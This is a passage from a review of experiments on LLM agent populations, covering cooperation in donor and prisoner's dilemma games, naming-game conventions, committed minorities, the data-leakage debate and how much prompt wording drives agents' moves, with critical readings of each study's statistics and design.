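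Agents that receive in the last round end up richer, so each generation played the game twice, and every agent was the recipient in one of the two final rounds. The six agents with the highest average final resources survived. Six new agents then received the survivors' strategies and final scores, along with the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." Each run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

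### What the 2024 models did

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by average final resources, which grow much faster than generosity because every gift doubles and the recipient can then pass it on. If all donors gave the same share in every round, the average agent would finish with the following amounts.

| Share donated each round | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
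| 40% | 172 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

The charts in a conference version, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), have scales that run to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o, which makes the differences between the models look larger than the differences in their donations.

Claude was the only model whose average resources rose over the generations. Resources declined in all five GPT-4o runs, though by tiny amounts, and rose in several Gemini runs before cooperation collapsed. In each model's best run, the average donation rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. These figures make all three models look better than they typically were, because Vallinder and Hughes picked the runs with the most resources in generation 10.

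The percentages are probably relative changes. A donation of 50 per cent would reach 73 per cent after nine relative increases of 4.35 per cent. If it rose by 4.35 percentage points each time instead, it would reach 89 per cent, and average resources would be about 12,000, twice the top of the chart.

Claude's five runs also differed greatly from one another. Cooperation never developed in two of them, where first-generation donations averaged 44 and 47 per cent. The averages in the three successful runs were 50, 53 and 54 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population inevitably ends in mutual defection if its initial cooperation is below some threshold.

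Five runs are weak evidence for a threshold. If first-generation donations did not affect the outcome, the two failed runs would still have the two lowest donation rates one time in ten, and the researchers proposed the threshold after seeing the results. The averages also cover the whole first generation, so they include agents' responses to one another. Compounding can also make a gradual difference look like a jump. On a chart that runs to 6,000, a population that donates 60 per cent looks much closer to failure than to one that donates 80 per cent.

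Vallinder and Hughes also plotted ten more Claude runs with the same settings, but did not list their first-generation donations. Those runs could be used for a proper test of the idea. For example, if four of the ten had failed and those four had the lowest first-generation donations, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 210. More runs would also be cheap, since a Claude run cost $10.21.

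### Punishment and a shorter trace

In a second version of the game, donors could also spend x units to take 2x away from the recipient. Average resources rose somewhat for Claude, fell substantially for Gemini and hardly changed for GPT-4o. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, compared with 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o agents and 0.06 per cent for Claude agents. Punishment by Gemini agents destroyed much wealth.

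Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use costly punishment to earn more. But agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters, or about four of the 7,200 in five runs of ten generations, which is too few to have done much to discipline free riders. If the option to punish helped at all, it probably worked as a threat, or through the wording of the prompt, which reminded agents that others might punish them too. The difference in earnings could also be due to chance, given how much Claude's runs varied without punishment.

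Shortening the trace from three donations to one weakened the rise in cooperation for Claude and removed it for Gemini. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that second-order information may allow more complex norms, or that agents may simply learn more from a longer trace about what is normal in the population.

Claude's strategies fit the second explanation better. Under a norm of justified punishment, A's small gift to B is excusable if B had been stingy. The three Claude strategies that Vallinder and Hughes print from generation 10 instead average A's donation with earlier ones in the chain, so the less B gave, the less A receives.

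### How a strategy text grew

One Claude agent in generation 1 planned to donate 40 per cent in the first round. After that, it would donate the average of the donations in the trace, but never less than 10 or more than 70 per cent. A Claude strategy from generation 10 is much longer:

- Start with 62 per cent.
- Afterwards, take a weighted average of the trace (76 per cent on A's donation, 19 on B's and 5 on C's) and add 19 percentage points, staying between 28 and 89 per cent.
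- If A gave less than 24 per cent, donate 47 per cent minus A's shortfall below 24, but at least 25 per cent.
- Raise all donations by 0.8 per cent every seven rounds, add a random adjustment of up to 2 per cent either way, and add 7 per cent in the final 14 per cent of rounds.

GPT-4o's strategy texts moved in the other direction. An agent in generation 1 started by donating 20 per cent, then added 10 points if the recipient had given more than half and subtracted 10 if it had given less, with a minimum of 10 per cent. An agent in generation 10 started at 6 per cent, then added 7 points if any donor in the trace had given more than 50 per cent and subtracted 4 if any had given less than 25, staying between 6 and 42 per cent.

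If all 12 agents had followed one of these texts, leaving out the random and time-based adjustments, their donations would have developed like this:

| Strategy followed by everyone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, generation 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude, generation 10 | 62% | 81% | 89% | 89% |
| GPT-4o, generation 1 | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-4o, generation 10 | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

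Claude's early rule keeps donations at whatever level the population starts with, while its later rule raises them to the rule's cap. A population that follows GPT-4o's later rule can never leave 6 per cent, because the rule increases donations only when they exceed 50 per cent but caps them at 42 per cent.

The texts also determine whether an agent gains by being generous. If an agent gives one extra unit and its next donor has as many resources as it does, the agent gets back 2w units, where w is the weight the donor places on the agent's last donation. With a full trace, w is 1/3 under Claude's early rule, so the agent gets back only 0.67 of a unit. Generous agents would fall behind stingy ones, even allowing for growing resources. Under the later rule, w is 0.76 and the return is 1.52 units, so an agent gains by giving more, but only up to a point. When everyone else gives 89 per cent,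 an agent could cut its own donation to 64 per cent and still receive 89, because the 19 points that the rule adds make up the difference.

These are single examples from randomly chosen agents, and the models may not have applied their own formulas correctly. Strategies became more complex in all three models, including GPT-4o, whose cooperation fell, so added complexity is not a sign of better adaptation. Some additions had no effect. The bonus for the final rounds never applied because agents didn't know when the game would end, and another Claude text includes an adjustment for rounds after the fifteenth, although the game had only twelve. Telling agents to modify advice encourages such additions whether or not they improve payoffs.

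### Selection, requested copying and rewriting

The experimenter decides who survives, using a cutoff by rank instead of a smooth probability like that of the Fermi rule.

The prompt then includes an instruction to copy. Newcomers read only successful strategies, so the strategies they write will resemble those of high earners even if they ignore the scores. They could also favour the highest scorer among the six survivors, which would be payoff-biased copying by the agent itself. Vallinder and Hughes did not test whether they do. Shuffling the scores among the six strategies would test this, because a newcomer that favours the highest score would then copy a different strategy.

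The third influence is the model's own tendency to shift advice in one direction when rewriting it. A model might make any advice more generous, or more cautious, regardless of which strategies had earned more.

A hypothetical example shows how to separate the effects of selection and rewriting. Suppose the population donates 50 per cent on average. The six survivors donated 54 per cent, and the six newcomers donate 58 per cent after reading the survivors' strategies. The next generation's average is then (54 + 58) / 2 = 56 per cent, a rise of 6 points. Selection accounts for 54 − 50 = 4 of those points. Rewriting accounts for the other 2, because newcomers donate 4 points more than survivors and make up half the population. If the survivors had donated 50 per cent, the same as the removed agents, rewriting could still have raised the average in every generation.

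In Claude's best run, survivors were more generous than the agents removed in six generations, compared with two in GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes read the Claude result as a sign of norms that reward cooperators, though they call the effect quite weak. Ten tosses of a fair coin give six or more heads 38 per cent of the time, so the result may be due to chance. They also found that Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors, and GPT-4o's less generous. This suggests that much of the change between generations came from rewriting strategies, which raised generosity for Claude and lowered it for GPT-4o. Changing the donation multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 gives a further clue, because it altered what giving earned but left the trends much the same. Cooperation still rose for Claude, changed little for Gemini and fell for GPT-4o.

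Vallinder and Hughes call the evidence on newcomers anecdotal and write that a rigorous test would compare new agents' strategies against a fixed background population. A fixed population matters because donations depend on partners as well as on strategies. In the hypothetical generation, survivors with unchanged texts might give 56 per cent instead of 54 in the next game because the newcomers around them give more. Newcomers might give 58 per cent because their partners are generous, not because they wrote a more generous rule. Testing old and new texts on the same invented traces would remove this difference in partners.

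### Rewriting without selection

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) added the random-selection control that the donor-game experiment lacked, but they used a different task. Twenty copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their system prompts, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. In one market, agents lost money for wrong answers, and in another, they paid for every output token. The program removed bankrupt agents and asked the model to rewrite, "with variation", the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. In the neutral condition, it removed two agents at random each round and had the prompts of randomly chosen agents rewritten. Each condition had ten runs.

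| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy rose by 29 points without any selection, about half the increase in the market that rewarded accuracy. With ten runs and a correction for multiple tests, this rise was not statistically significant, and Pilgrim and colleagues conclude only that they can't rule out a rewriting bias. The runs without selection also involved about two and a half times as many rewrites as the accuracy market, which would exaggerate any bias. Still, someone who saw only the accuracy market could easily attribute the whole increase to selection.

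When tokens cost money, selection clearly dominated. Both measures fell well below their levels in the neutral condition, and in eight of ten runs every agent in the last round descended from a single founder. The experimenter's rule alone produced this adaptation, because the agents never learned the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not deliberately copy high earners or plan for survival. A donor-game equivalent of the neutral condition would choose the six survivors at random but still present their strategies to newcomers as the best-performing ones, to keep the prompt the same.

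Other studies combine these influences differently. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned strategies to agents in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, then changed the assignments using a pairwise imitation rule. The agents followed their assigned strategies faithfully but had little part in revising them. When the prompts gave no explicit values for punishment, defectors took over by the second iteration, while higher punishment costs led the population to cooperate. In the fishing study, agents do rewrite policies and then vote on them, but Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting norms depend on the model's biases and the prompt design as well as on the vote.

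### Gossip and reflection

Later studies dropped the generations and changed what agents know about each other. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), agents played a donor game in which only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. In one version, the recipient then sent a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and donors could read all earlier messages. In the game without a stated end, the share of donors who gave changed as follows.

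| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The increase came entirely from how the models responded to different prompts, since nobody removed agents or rewrote their strategies. Theory also allows such an increase among selfish players. A donor who refuses saves c now but may lose b in the next round, when it is the recipient. If future payoffs count for a fraction γ of present ones, giving can benefit the donor when γb ≥ c, provided others hear about refusals. This argument fails in games with a known last round, and there the reasoning models mostly refused even with gossip, while some chat models kept giving.

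Zhu and colleagues fairly object that a central program in Vallinder and Hughes's experiment supplied reliable information about everyone's behaviour. They also object that the game was finite, and that selfish players in a finite game should never give. But that prediction depends on reasoning backwards from a known last round, and the agents did not know which round was last.

Each agent also revised its strategy within a single game by writing a reflection on how to earn more, which was stored and included in later prompts. Zhu and colleagues found that some weaker models cooperated less when these reflections were removed from memory, but that reflection was not the main driver of cooperation. The form of the gossip mattered more. Cooperation dropped sharply when they replaced messages with a 0 or a 1 without explaining which was good. The scale of tones may have suggested to agents that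 they should reward givers and shun refusers, so the experimenters probably supplied part of the norm.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* compared models with and without explicit reasoning in six games and found that reasoning consistently reduced cooperation and norm enforcement. In the gossip experiments, by contrast, reasoning models often gave when giving could raise their own payoff, and refused when it could not. This suggests that reasoning models respond more strongly to incentives, which can raise or lower cooperation depending on the game.

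### Newer models in mixed company

*CoopEval* tested six model configurations together, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It used four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, but not the donor game. In the reputation games, agents met new partners every round and saw what those partners had done recently. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 the payoff from universal cooperation, the average was 0.07 in one-shot games. It was 0.32 when agents saw only their partner's past interactions, 0.23 when they also saw the past interactions of that partner's earlier partners, and 0.59 when they played repeatedly with the same partner.

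The extra information therefore helped less than the simpler record, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash had cooperated more with a longer trace. The uncertainty ranges of the two reputation averages overlap, and the experiments differ in their games, models and descriptions of the past. Even so, the benefit of a longer trace found in 2024 does not seem to hold for language-model agents in general.

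*CoopEval* also applies a discrete-time replicator equation to a hypothetical population of these models, which simulates selection without any rewriting. After 1,000 steps, the average for repeated play rises from 0.59 to 0.99, because models that cooperate successfully with one another displace the rest. The same calculation was not possible for the reputation games, because each agent meets many partners and a payoff cannot be attributed to a single pairing of models.

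## How does a population of agents settle on one name?

In the donor game, the experimenter's selection of survivors is hard to separate from the agents' own choices. The naming game avoids this because the same agents play throughout. In each interaction, two agents each propose a name. Both gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. This is a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma, because once everyone uses the same name, an agent that deviates lowers its own score. The game therefore shows how agents update their choices, but not how they respond to the temptation to defect.

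In the version that theorists study, each agent has a list of words. A speaker picks a word from its list, or invents one if the list is empty. If the hearer also has the word, both delete all their other words. Otherwise, the hearer adds it to its list. The lists grow at first, but eventually every agent has the same single word, even though the rules involve only the current speaker and hearer.

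Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the game in populations of 24. The program drew random pairs, and each agent chose one of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five interactions and showed the ten letters in a new random order each time. Each population consisted of copies of one model, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. With every model, the populations settled on a single letter. Most did so by about round 15, but those using Llama 2, the oldest of the four models, took longer. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached agreement.

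The prompt describes a 100-round game between Player 1 and Player 2, with no mention of a population, and asks which action Player 1 should play. The model therefore answers as an outside observer advising Player 1, and the program treats that advice as the agent's own move. The prompt also attributes the moves of up to five different partners to one "Player 2". It tells the model to think step by step but asks for the letter before the reason, and the researchers limited replies to six tokens, so the agents chose their letters without first writing out any reasoning.

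### Keep after a match, switch after a mismatch

The agents' rule is easiest to see when they have only two names to choose from, the letters Q and M. Flint Ashery and colleagues recorded which letter Llama 3.1 chose in its second interaction after each possible outcome of the first.

| Agent played | Partner played | Agent plays Q next | Agent plays M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q | Q | 99.7% | 0.3% |
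| M | M | 1.0% | 99.0% |
| Q | M | 4.9% | 95.1% |
| M | Q | 99.5% | 0.5% |

On average, the agent keeps its letter 99.4 per cent of the time after a match and switches 97.3 per cent of the time after a mismatch. Because there are only two letters, switching means taking the partner's letter, so the agent almost always plays what its last partner played.

If agents looked only at their last interaction, this rule would not produce a convention. When an agent playing Q met one playing M, both would switch, and when two agents matched, neither would, so the number of agents on each letter would stay the same. A population that started with 12 agents on each letter would stay evenly split, apart from occasional errors. Agreement must therefore depend on how agents use the older interactions in their prompts.

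The keep-or-switch rule may come from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Flint Ashery and colleagues queried a version of Llama 3.1 without this training to find out whether the training causes the model to favour one name. It does not seem to, because this version also favoured one, but it barely followed the rule. Averaged over the two names, it kept its choice after about 58 per cent of matches and switched after about 44 per cent of mismatches. The comparison is rough, because the researchers used random strings instead of letters for this test and ran a compressed copy of the model.

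### From a small asymmetry to a shared letter

Llama 3.1 chose M 50.8 per cent of the time with no history and 48.7 per cent of the time in the second interaction, averaged over the four possible outcomes of the first. Neither figure differs significantly from 50 per cent. In the third interaction, the model shows a preference. Each row of the table describes two mirror-image histories, with M and Q exchanged.

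| First two interactions | Agent then plays M, if X is M | Agent then plays Q, if X is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Played X and missed, switched and missed again | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| Matched on X, then played X and missed | 15.9% | 6.4% |
| Missed, then matched on X | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Matched on X twice | 99.9% | 98.9% |

M has the higher figure in every row, whereas an agent that treated the letters alike would have the same figures in both columns. The gap is widest in the first row, where the two players seem to have switched to each other's letter at the same time. There, an agent that started with M usually goes back to it, while one that started with Q goes back less than half the time.

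Averaged over these eight histories, agents choose M 56.3 per cent of the time. If two such agents meet, they match on M with probability 0.563² ≈ 0.32 and on Q with probability 0.437² ≈ 0.19, so about 62 per cent of matches are on M. Agents nearly always keep a letter that has just matched, and after a later mismatch they are slower to leave M than Q. Both effects increase the share of M, which makes further matches on M more likely. All 40 populations of Llama 3.1 agents ended up on M.

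Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, meaning that a population favours one convention even though its agents had no preference at the start. They report it for all four models, but the evidence varies in strength. Populations settled on M in all 40 runs with Llama 3 and 36 of 40 with Llama 2, but only 26 of 40 with Claude. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as Claude's about 8 per cent of the time. With Llama 3, populations settled on F rather than J in 24 of 40 runs, which is also compatible with chance.

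The agents are unbiased only when their history is empty. A single copy of the model is already more likely to choose M after certain histories, and playing in a population produces those histories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) showed each of four models every possible history for a pair of words and recorded the probability of each reply. They then used these probabilities to simulate populations without calling the models again, and the results agreed closely with those from live agents.

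The word pairs came from research on social bias, and populations often settled on a word that the models' first choices would not have predicted. Llama initially favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more converged on "gay". For "her" and "his", the models had nearly the same initial tendencies, yet populations of QwQ-32B and Phi-4 settled on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama on "his". In small groups, a few chance matches early on can decide the outcome. As groups grow, chance matters less, and eventually the same word wins every run. The group size at which this happened ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

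For very large populations, Flint and colleagues derive an equation:

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

Here x_k is the share of agents whose memory contains history k, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with history i has history k after meeting an agent with history j. The first term covers agents whose history changes through interaction, and the sum covers agents that arrive at history k. Unlike the replicator equation, this one does not compare payoffs with an average.

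### Copying, reciprocity or prediction

Payoff-biased copying cannot explain the keep-or-switch rule. Both partners earn 100 after a match and lose 50 after a mismatch, so neither ever earns more than the other. When payoffs are equal, a player following the Fermi rule takes the partner's letter with probability 1/2, whatever the value of β, but Llama 3.1 took it 97.3 per cent of the time.

Conditional reciprocity does not fit well either. Neither letter is more cooperative than the other, so an agent has no favour to return or offence to punish. Playing the partner's last letter looks like tit-for-tat, but with only two letters it also looks like win-stay, lose-shift, since an agent that gives up its own letter can only switch to its partner's.

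Giving agents more letters to choose from distinguishes these possibilities. Suppose an agent chooses from ten letters and plays M while its partner plays Y. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the agent would give up M but could switch to any of the other nine letters. An agent that expects partners to repeat themselves would choose Y.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, made this comparison with ten letters and the same payoffs. In 432 runs, 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash played on the eight networks that He and colleagues also used for their search task. The researchers compared the agents' choices with two learning rules. Under reinforcement learning, an agent scores each letter by the average payoff it earned when playing it, and untried letters score zero. Under fictitious play, an agent estimates what the next partner will choose from what recent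 partners chose. If partners played a letter in a share b of the remembered interactions, the letter's expected payoff is

100b − 50(1 − b)

After the mismatch between M and Y, reinforcement learning gives M a score of −50 and every other letter zero. Fictitious play gives Y a score of 100 and every other letter −50.

Fictitious play fitted the choices better whether agents remembered two, five or ten interactions, and its advantage was largest with a memory of two. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert conclude that the agents adapt to beliefs about their partners and not to their own rewards. Their evidence shows that the agents use their partners' choices, but agents could do this without forming beliefs about their partners. An agent could instead score each letter by the average payoff it would have earned by playing that letter in every remembered interaction. This average is again 100b − 50(1 − b),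 so the two explanations predict the same choices.

The prompt's instruction to decide which letter was "most likely to result in a success in the next round" may also have encouraged the agents to predict. The researchers did not compare this wording with a neutral one. They showed 240 of the histories to two other models with the same prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 made the same choice as Gemini about 95 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o mini about 94 per cent.

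### How many stubborn agents overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly agents hold a convention. They filled every agent's memory with matches on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always play the other letter. The table shows the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the convention.

| Model | Convention is Q | Convention is M |
|---|---|---|
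| Llama 3 | 2% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 21% |
| Llama 2 | 46% | 67% |

In a well-known experiment with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent. A simple calculation gives another standard of comparison. If agents always played their last partner's letter, a single committed agent would eventually convert everyone, because it would keep winning over those it met and never switch itself. Suppose instead that each ordinary agent plays the letter that most of its last five partners played. If committed agents make up a share p of a large population, the share x of all agents that play their letter settles where

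x = p + (1 − p) f(x)

where f(x) is the chance that at least three of five random partners played it. When p is below about 0.165, this equation has a solution with a small x, and the convention survives. Above that value, the only solution is x = 1, and the minority wins. An agent that just counts its partners' letters therefore gives way to a minority of about 17 per cent.

Claude's threshold of 5 agents in 24 is close to this. Llama 3.1 deviates from it in both directions, depending on which letter is the convention. Its agents kept M until the committed minority reached 42 per cent, but they abandoned Q without any committed agents, although all five interactions in every agent's prompt were matches on Q.

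Llama 2's threshold of 67 per cent is harder to interpret. At that level, most partners play the new letter, so an agent that holds out loses points in most interactions. Llama 2 may have misread its history, since it was relatively poor at counting how often it had played a letter in a comprehension test. Llama 3's two figures come from a different set-up, with 48 agents, a memory of three interactions and only three runs per test. If agents with that memory counted their partners' letters, the threshold would be about 11 per cent, close to the 12.5 per cent that Llama 3 needed to give up M.

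The threshold also depends on where the committed agents are in the network. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated large networks using the reply probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted. On a network of 10,000 agents where some had many more neighbours than others, the median threshold was 3 per cent if committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 per cent if they were placed at random and 35 per cent if they held the least-connected positions. A committed agent in a well-connected position takes part in more interactions, so it appears in more agents' histories.

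Whether a population agrees can also depend on whether agents keep the same neighbours. When Llama agents chose between "young" and "old", well-mixed populations of 1,000 or more never settled on one word, but populations in which each agent had four fixed neighbours always did. Passaro and colleagues then kept the number of neighbours the same but reshuffled the links before every interaction, and the populations again failed to agree. For this pair of words, agents apparently need to meet the same partners repeatedly to reach agreement.

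Local agreement can also prevent global agreement. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, different parts of a network often kept different letters, especially in the more clustered networks. Longer memories made this worse. In the less clustered networks, pairs at the end matched 99.6 per cent of the time when agents remembered two interactions, but only 85.2 per cent when they remembered ten. An agent that remembers ten interactions still counts letters that its neighbours have already given up.

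### Did the agents already know the answer?

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these conventions emerge spontaneously. They raise two objections, one about the simulation code and one about the models' training data.

They say a line in the code prunes an agent's list to the last matched word, as in the theoretical model. A word that has matched once would then be likely to match again, whatever the language model does. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues defend such a rule as a standard part of the naming game. They add that sticking with a matched word can slow global agreement, because different pairs first agree on different words.

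This reply does not settle how much the pruning contributed, but other evidence answers the objection better. Llama 3.1 left a matched letter 84 or 94 per cent of the time when the next interaction failed, which would have been impossible if a match had removed every other letter from an agent's options. Later populations also reached agreement without pruning. Flint and colleagues' simulated agents always had both words available. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents saw all ten letters every time, although many of their networks kept more than one letter.

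The objection carries more weight against *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), which builds in the pruning on purpose. The program proposes a word and asks the listening model, "Do we add w to the list?" If the model answers yes, the program deletes all other words from both agents' lists, although the question implies only an addition. If it answers no and the word is new, the program adds the word. According to the paper's theory, the model also needs to contribute little. A population moves towards agreement when 3π − 2φ − 1 > 0, where π is the chance that a listener accepts a word it already has and φ is the chance that it accepts a new one. A listener that rejects every new word and accepts familiar ones only 40 per cent of the time would satisfy this condition.

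Barrie and Törnberg mainly object that the models may know the game from their training data and reproduce what they have read. To test this, they described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful move, but they were less reliable at predicting that everyone would converge.

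Flint Ashery and colleagues respond that the models misunderstand an important part of the game. When the researchers asked several models whether they were facing one player or a population, every answer was one player. Agents that locked in their first successful letter, as GPT-4.1 had recommended to Barrie and Törnberg, would leave the population divided among several letters. Flint Ashery and colleagues also argue that if agents were following a memorised script, they would not give in to a committed minority, and Llama 3.1 would not abandon an established convention on its own.

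These arguments count against a script with a fixed ending, but not against a memorised rule. A model could have learned from textbooks to repeat what worked and otherwise follow its partner. Such agents would also give in to a committed minority, and the population could still settle on different letters in different runs. Barrie and Törnberg's test shows what the models can report when asked, but not whether they use this knowledge when choosing a letter. The version of Llama 3.1 without instruction training presumably learned from much the same literature but hardly followed the rule, so exposure to that literature is not enough to produce the behaviour.

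In studying how agents revise their choices, whether they update at all matters more than where the rule came from. Copies of one model can agree without updating if they share a preference. When Flint Ashery and colleagues let Llama 3 agents choose from the whole alphabet, the agents overwhelmingly started with A, and every population converged on A. Agreement in that case is almost no evidence of how agents respond to one another.

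Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a similar shortcut in naming games with open-weight models. Every agent saw the ten names in the same order, and the populations seemed to agree through a shared preference instead of negotiation. When each agent saw the names in its own order, agreement took 1.5 to 2.5 times longer in seven of eight models and became unreliable in the eighth. Flint Ashery and colleagues had already randomised the order in their experiments, so their populations could not agree just by picking the first letter on the list.

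Randomising the order does not remove a shared preference for a particular letter. Mixing models with different preferences would be a stronger test, because agents would have to adapt to partners that don't share their initial preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues suggest this for future work, but all of these studies use populations made up of copies of a single model.

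## How much does the wording of the prompt decide?

Copies of one model share both preferences and a prompt. If the prompt's wording largely determines their moves, a population can seem to have learned to cooperate or defect when each agent is only following instructions. In the spatial search task, adding one sentence to the prompt raised payoffs more than any change to the network did. In social dilemmas, researchers have also given their agents quite different goals.

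### Four goals and what they could produce

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had pairs of older open-weight models play 50-round games. They prompted each agent to maximise its own cumulative payoff and to consider the opponent's likely strategy given past play. The table compares this goal with three from experiments described earlier.

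| Goal in the prompt | Experiment | What the wording alone could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Pretend to be a human in a laboratory and earn as many points as you can | Han and colleagues | Cooperation about half the time, as in many experiments with people |
| Earn as many points as possible in the long run | Fontana and colleagues | Early cooperation, because "long run" hints at future rewards |
| Have as many units as possible at the end, when the best half survive | Vallinder and Hughes | Small gifts, because each gift helps a rival |
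| Maximise your total payoff and consider the opponent's past play | Lekeas and Stamatopoulos | Retaliation, because the prompt draws attention to past defections |

GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time on every ring that Han and colleagues tried. A model imitating a typical volunteer might do the same regardless of what its neighbours did. In the donor game, a gift of one unit leaves the donor one unit poorer and a possible rival two units richer, so an agent trying to rank highly would give little from the start, as GPT-4o did. But Claude's gifts rose over the generations under the same instructions, so the wording alone cannot explain the trends, which also depend on the model.

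Agents' behaviour can show a trend over the rounds even when their stated goal stays the same, if another part of the prompt changes. In Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' experiment, every message gave the agents the round number. A model trained on accounts of such experiments might cooperate less in round 10 than in round 1 simply because people usually do. An experimenter could check this by presenting the same neighbours' moves in every prompt but labelling the round as 2 in some and 40 in others.

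### The same game among executives and among friends

*Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) was an early test of wording. It combined four games with five stories, including a meeting between two chief executives and a chat between two friends trying to reach a compromise. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each made 300 separate choices per combination. The agents had no history to respond to, so any difference between stories had to come from the text.

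In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) read the approximate cooperation rates off the published charts. The table includes Snowdrift, a game in which cooperating is the better reply to a defector, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends | Snowdrift, business | Snowdrift, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
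| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% | 13% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% | 14% | 93% |

Lorè and Heydari also estimated how much the games and stories each helped to predict the models' choices. They describe GPT-3.5 as highly sensitive to the story and GPT-4 as more responsive to the game. This seems to contradict the table because they compare the two influences within each model. The story mattered more than the game for GPT-3.5, but neither mattered much because the model mostly defected. Its scores for all games and stories add up to only about 0.05, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4. GPT-4's average score for stories is low because four of the five had little influence, while the story about friends mattered about as much as a typical game.

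Instruction-following explains only part of these large effects. The phrase "trying to reach a compromise" is close to a request to cooperate, but GPT-4 also justified cooperation between friends by citing their long-term relationship, which the rules gave it no reason to expect. The story may therefore have changed what the model expected to happen later. To separate these influences, researchers would need to test prompts with friends who have no stated aim and executives who seek a compromise.

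### Prose, bullet points and newer models

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested newer models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, with 30 runs per condition. They varied the format of the agent's persona, the framing of the game and the presentation of its history. According to *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier paper by the same team, the persona was always a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, and only the format changed, from a paragraph to a bullet list or a table.

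With the paragraph, two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time, compared with 23.0 per cent with the bullet list. The table shows the largest difference between any two versions of each feature, in percentage points.

| Feature of the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona format | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
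| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

Choosing the largest of several differences exaggerates small effects, and only GPT-5.2's history effect is statistically significant. But chance cannot explain the persona effects in the first three models. Since the goal stayed the same, those effects also show that the instruction to "maximise your payoff" determines little about how a model plays. In a repeated game, a payoff-maximiser might cooperate to keep its partner cooperating or defect to exploit it.

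Changing the format from a paragraph to a bullet list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played a copy of itself, but by 27 points on average across four scripted partners. Claude and Gemini were also affected more when playing copies of themselves than when playing scripted partners, while DeepSeek was affected less.

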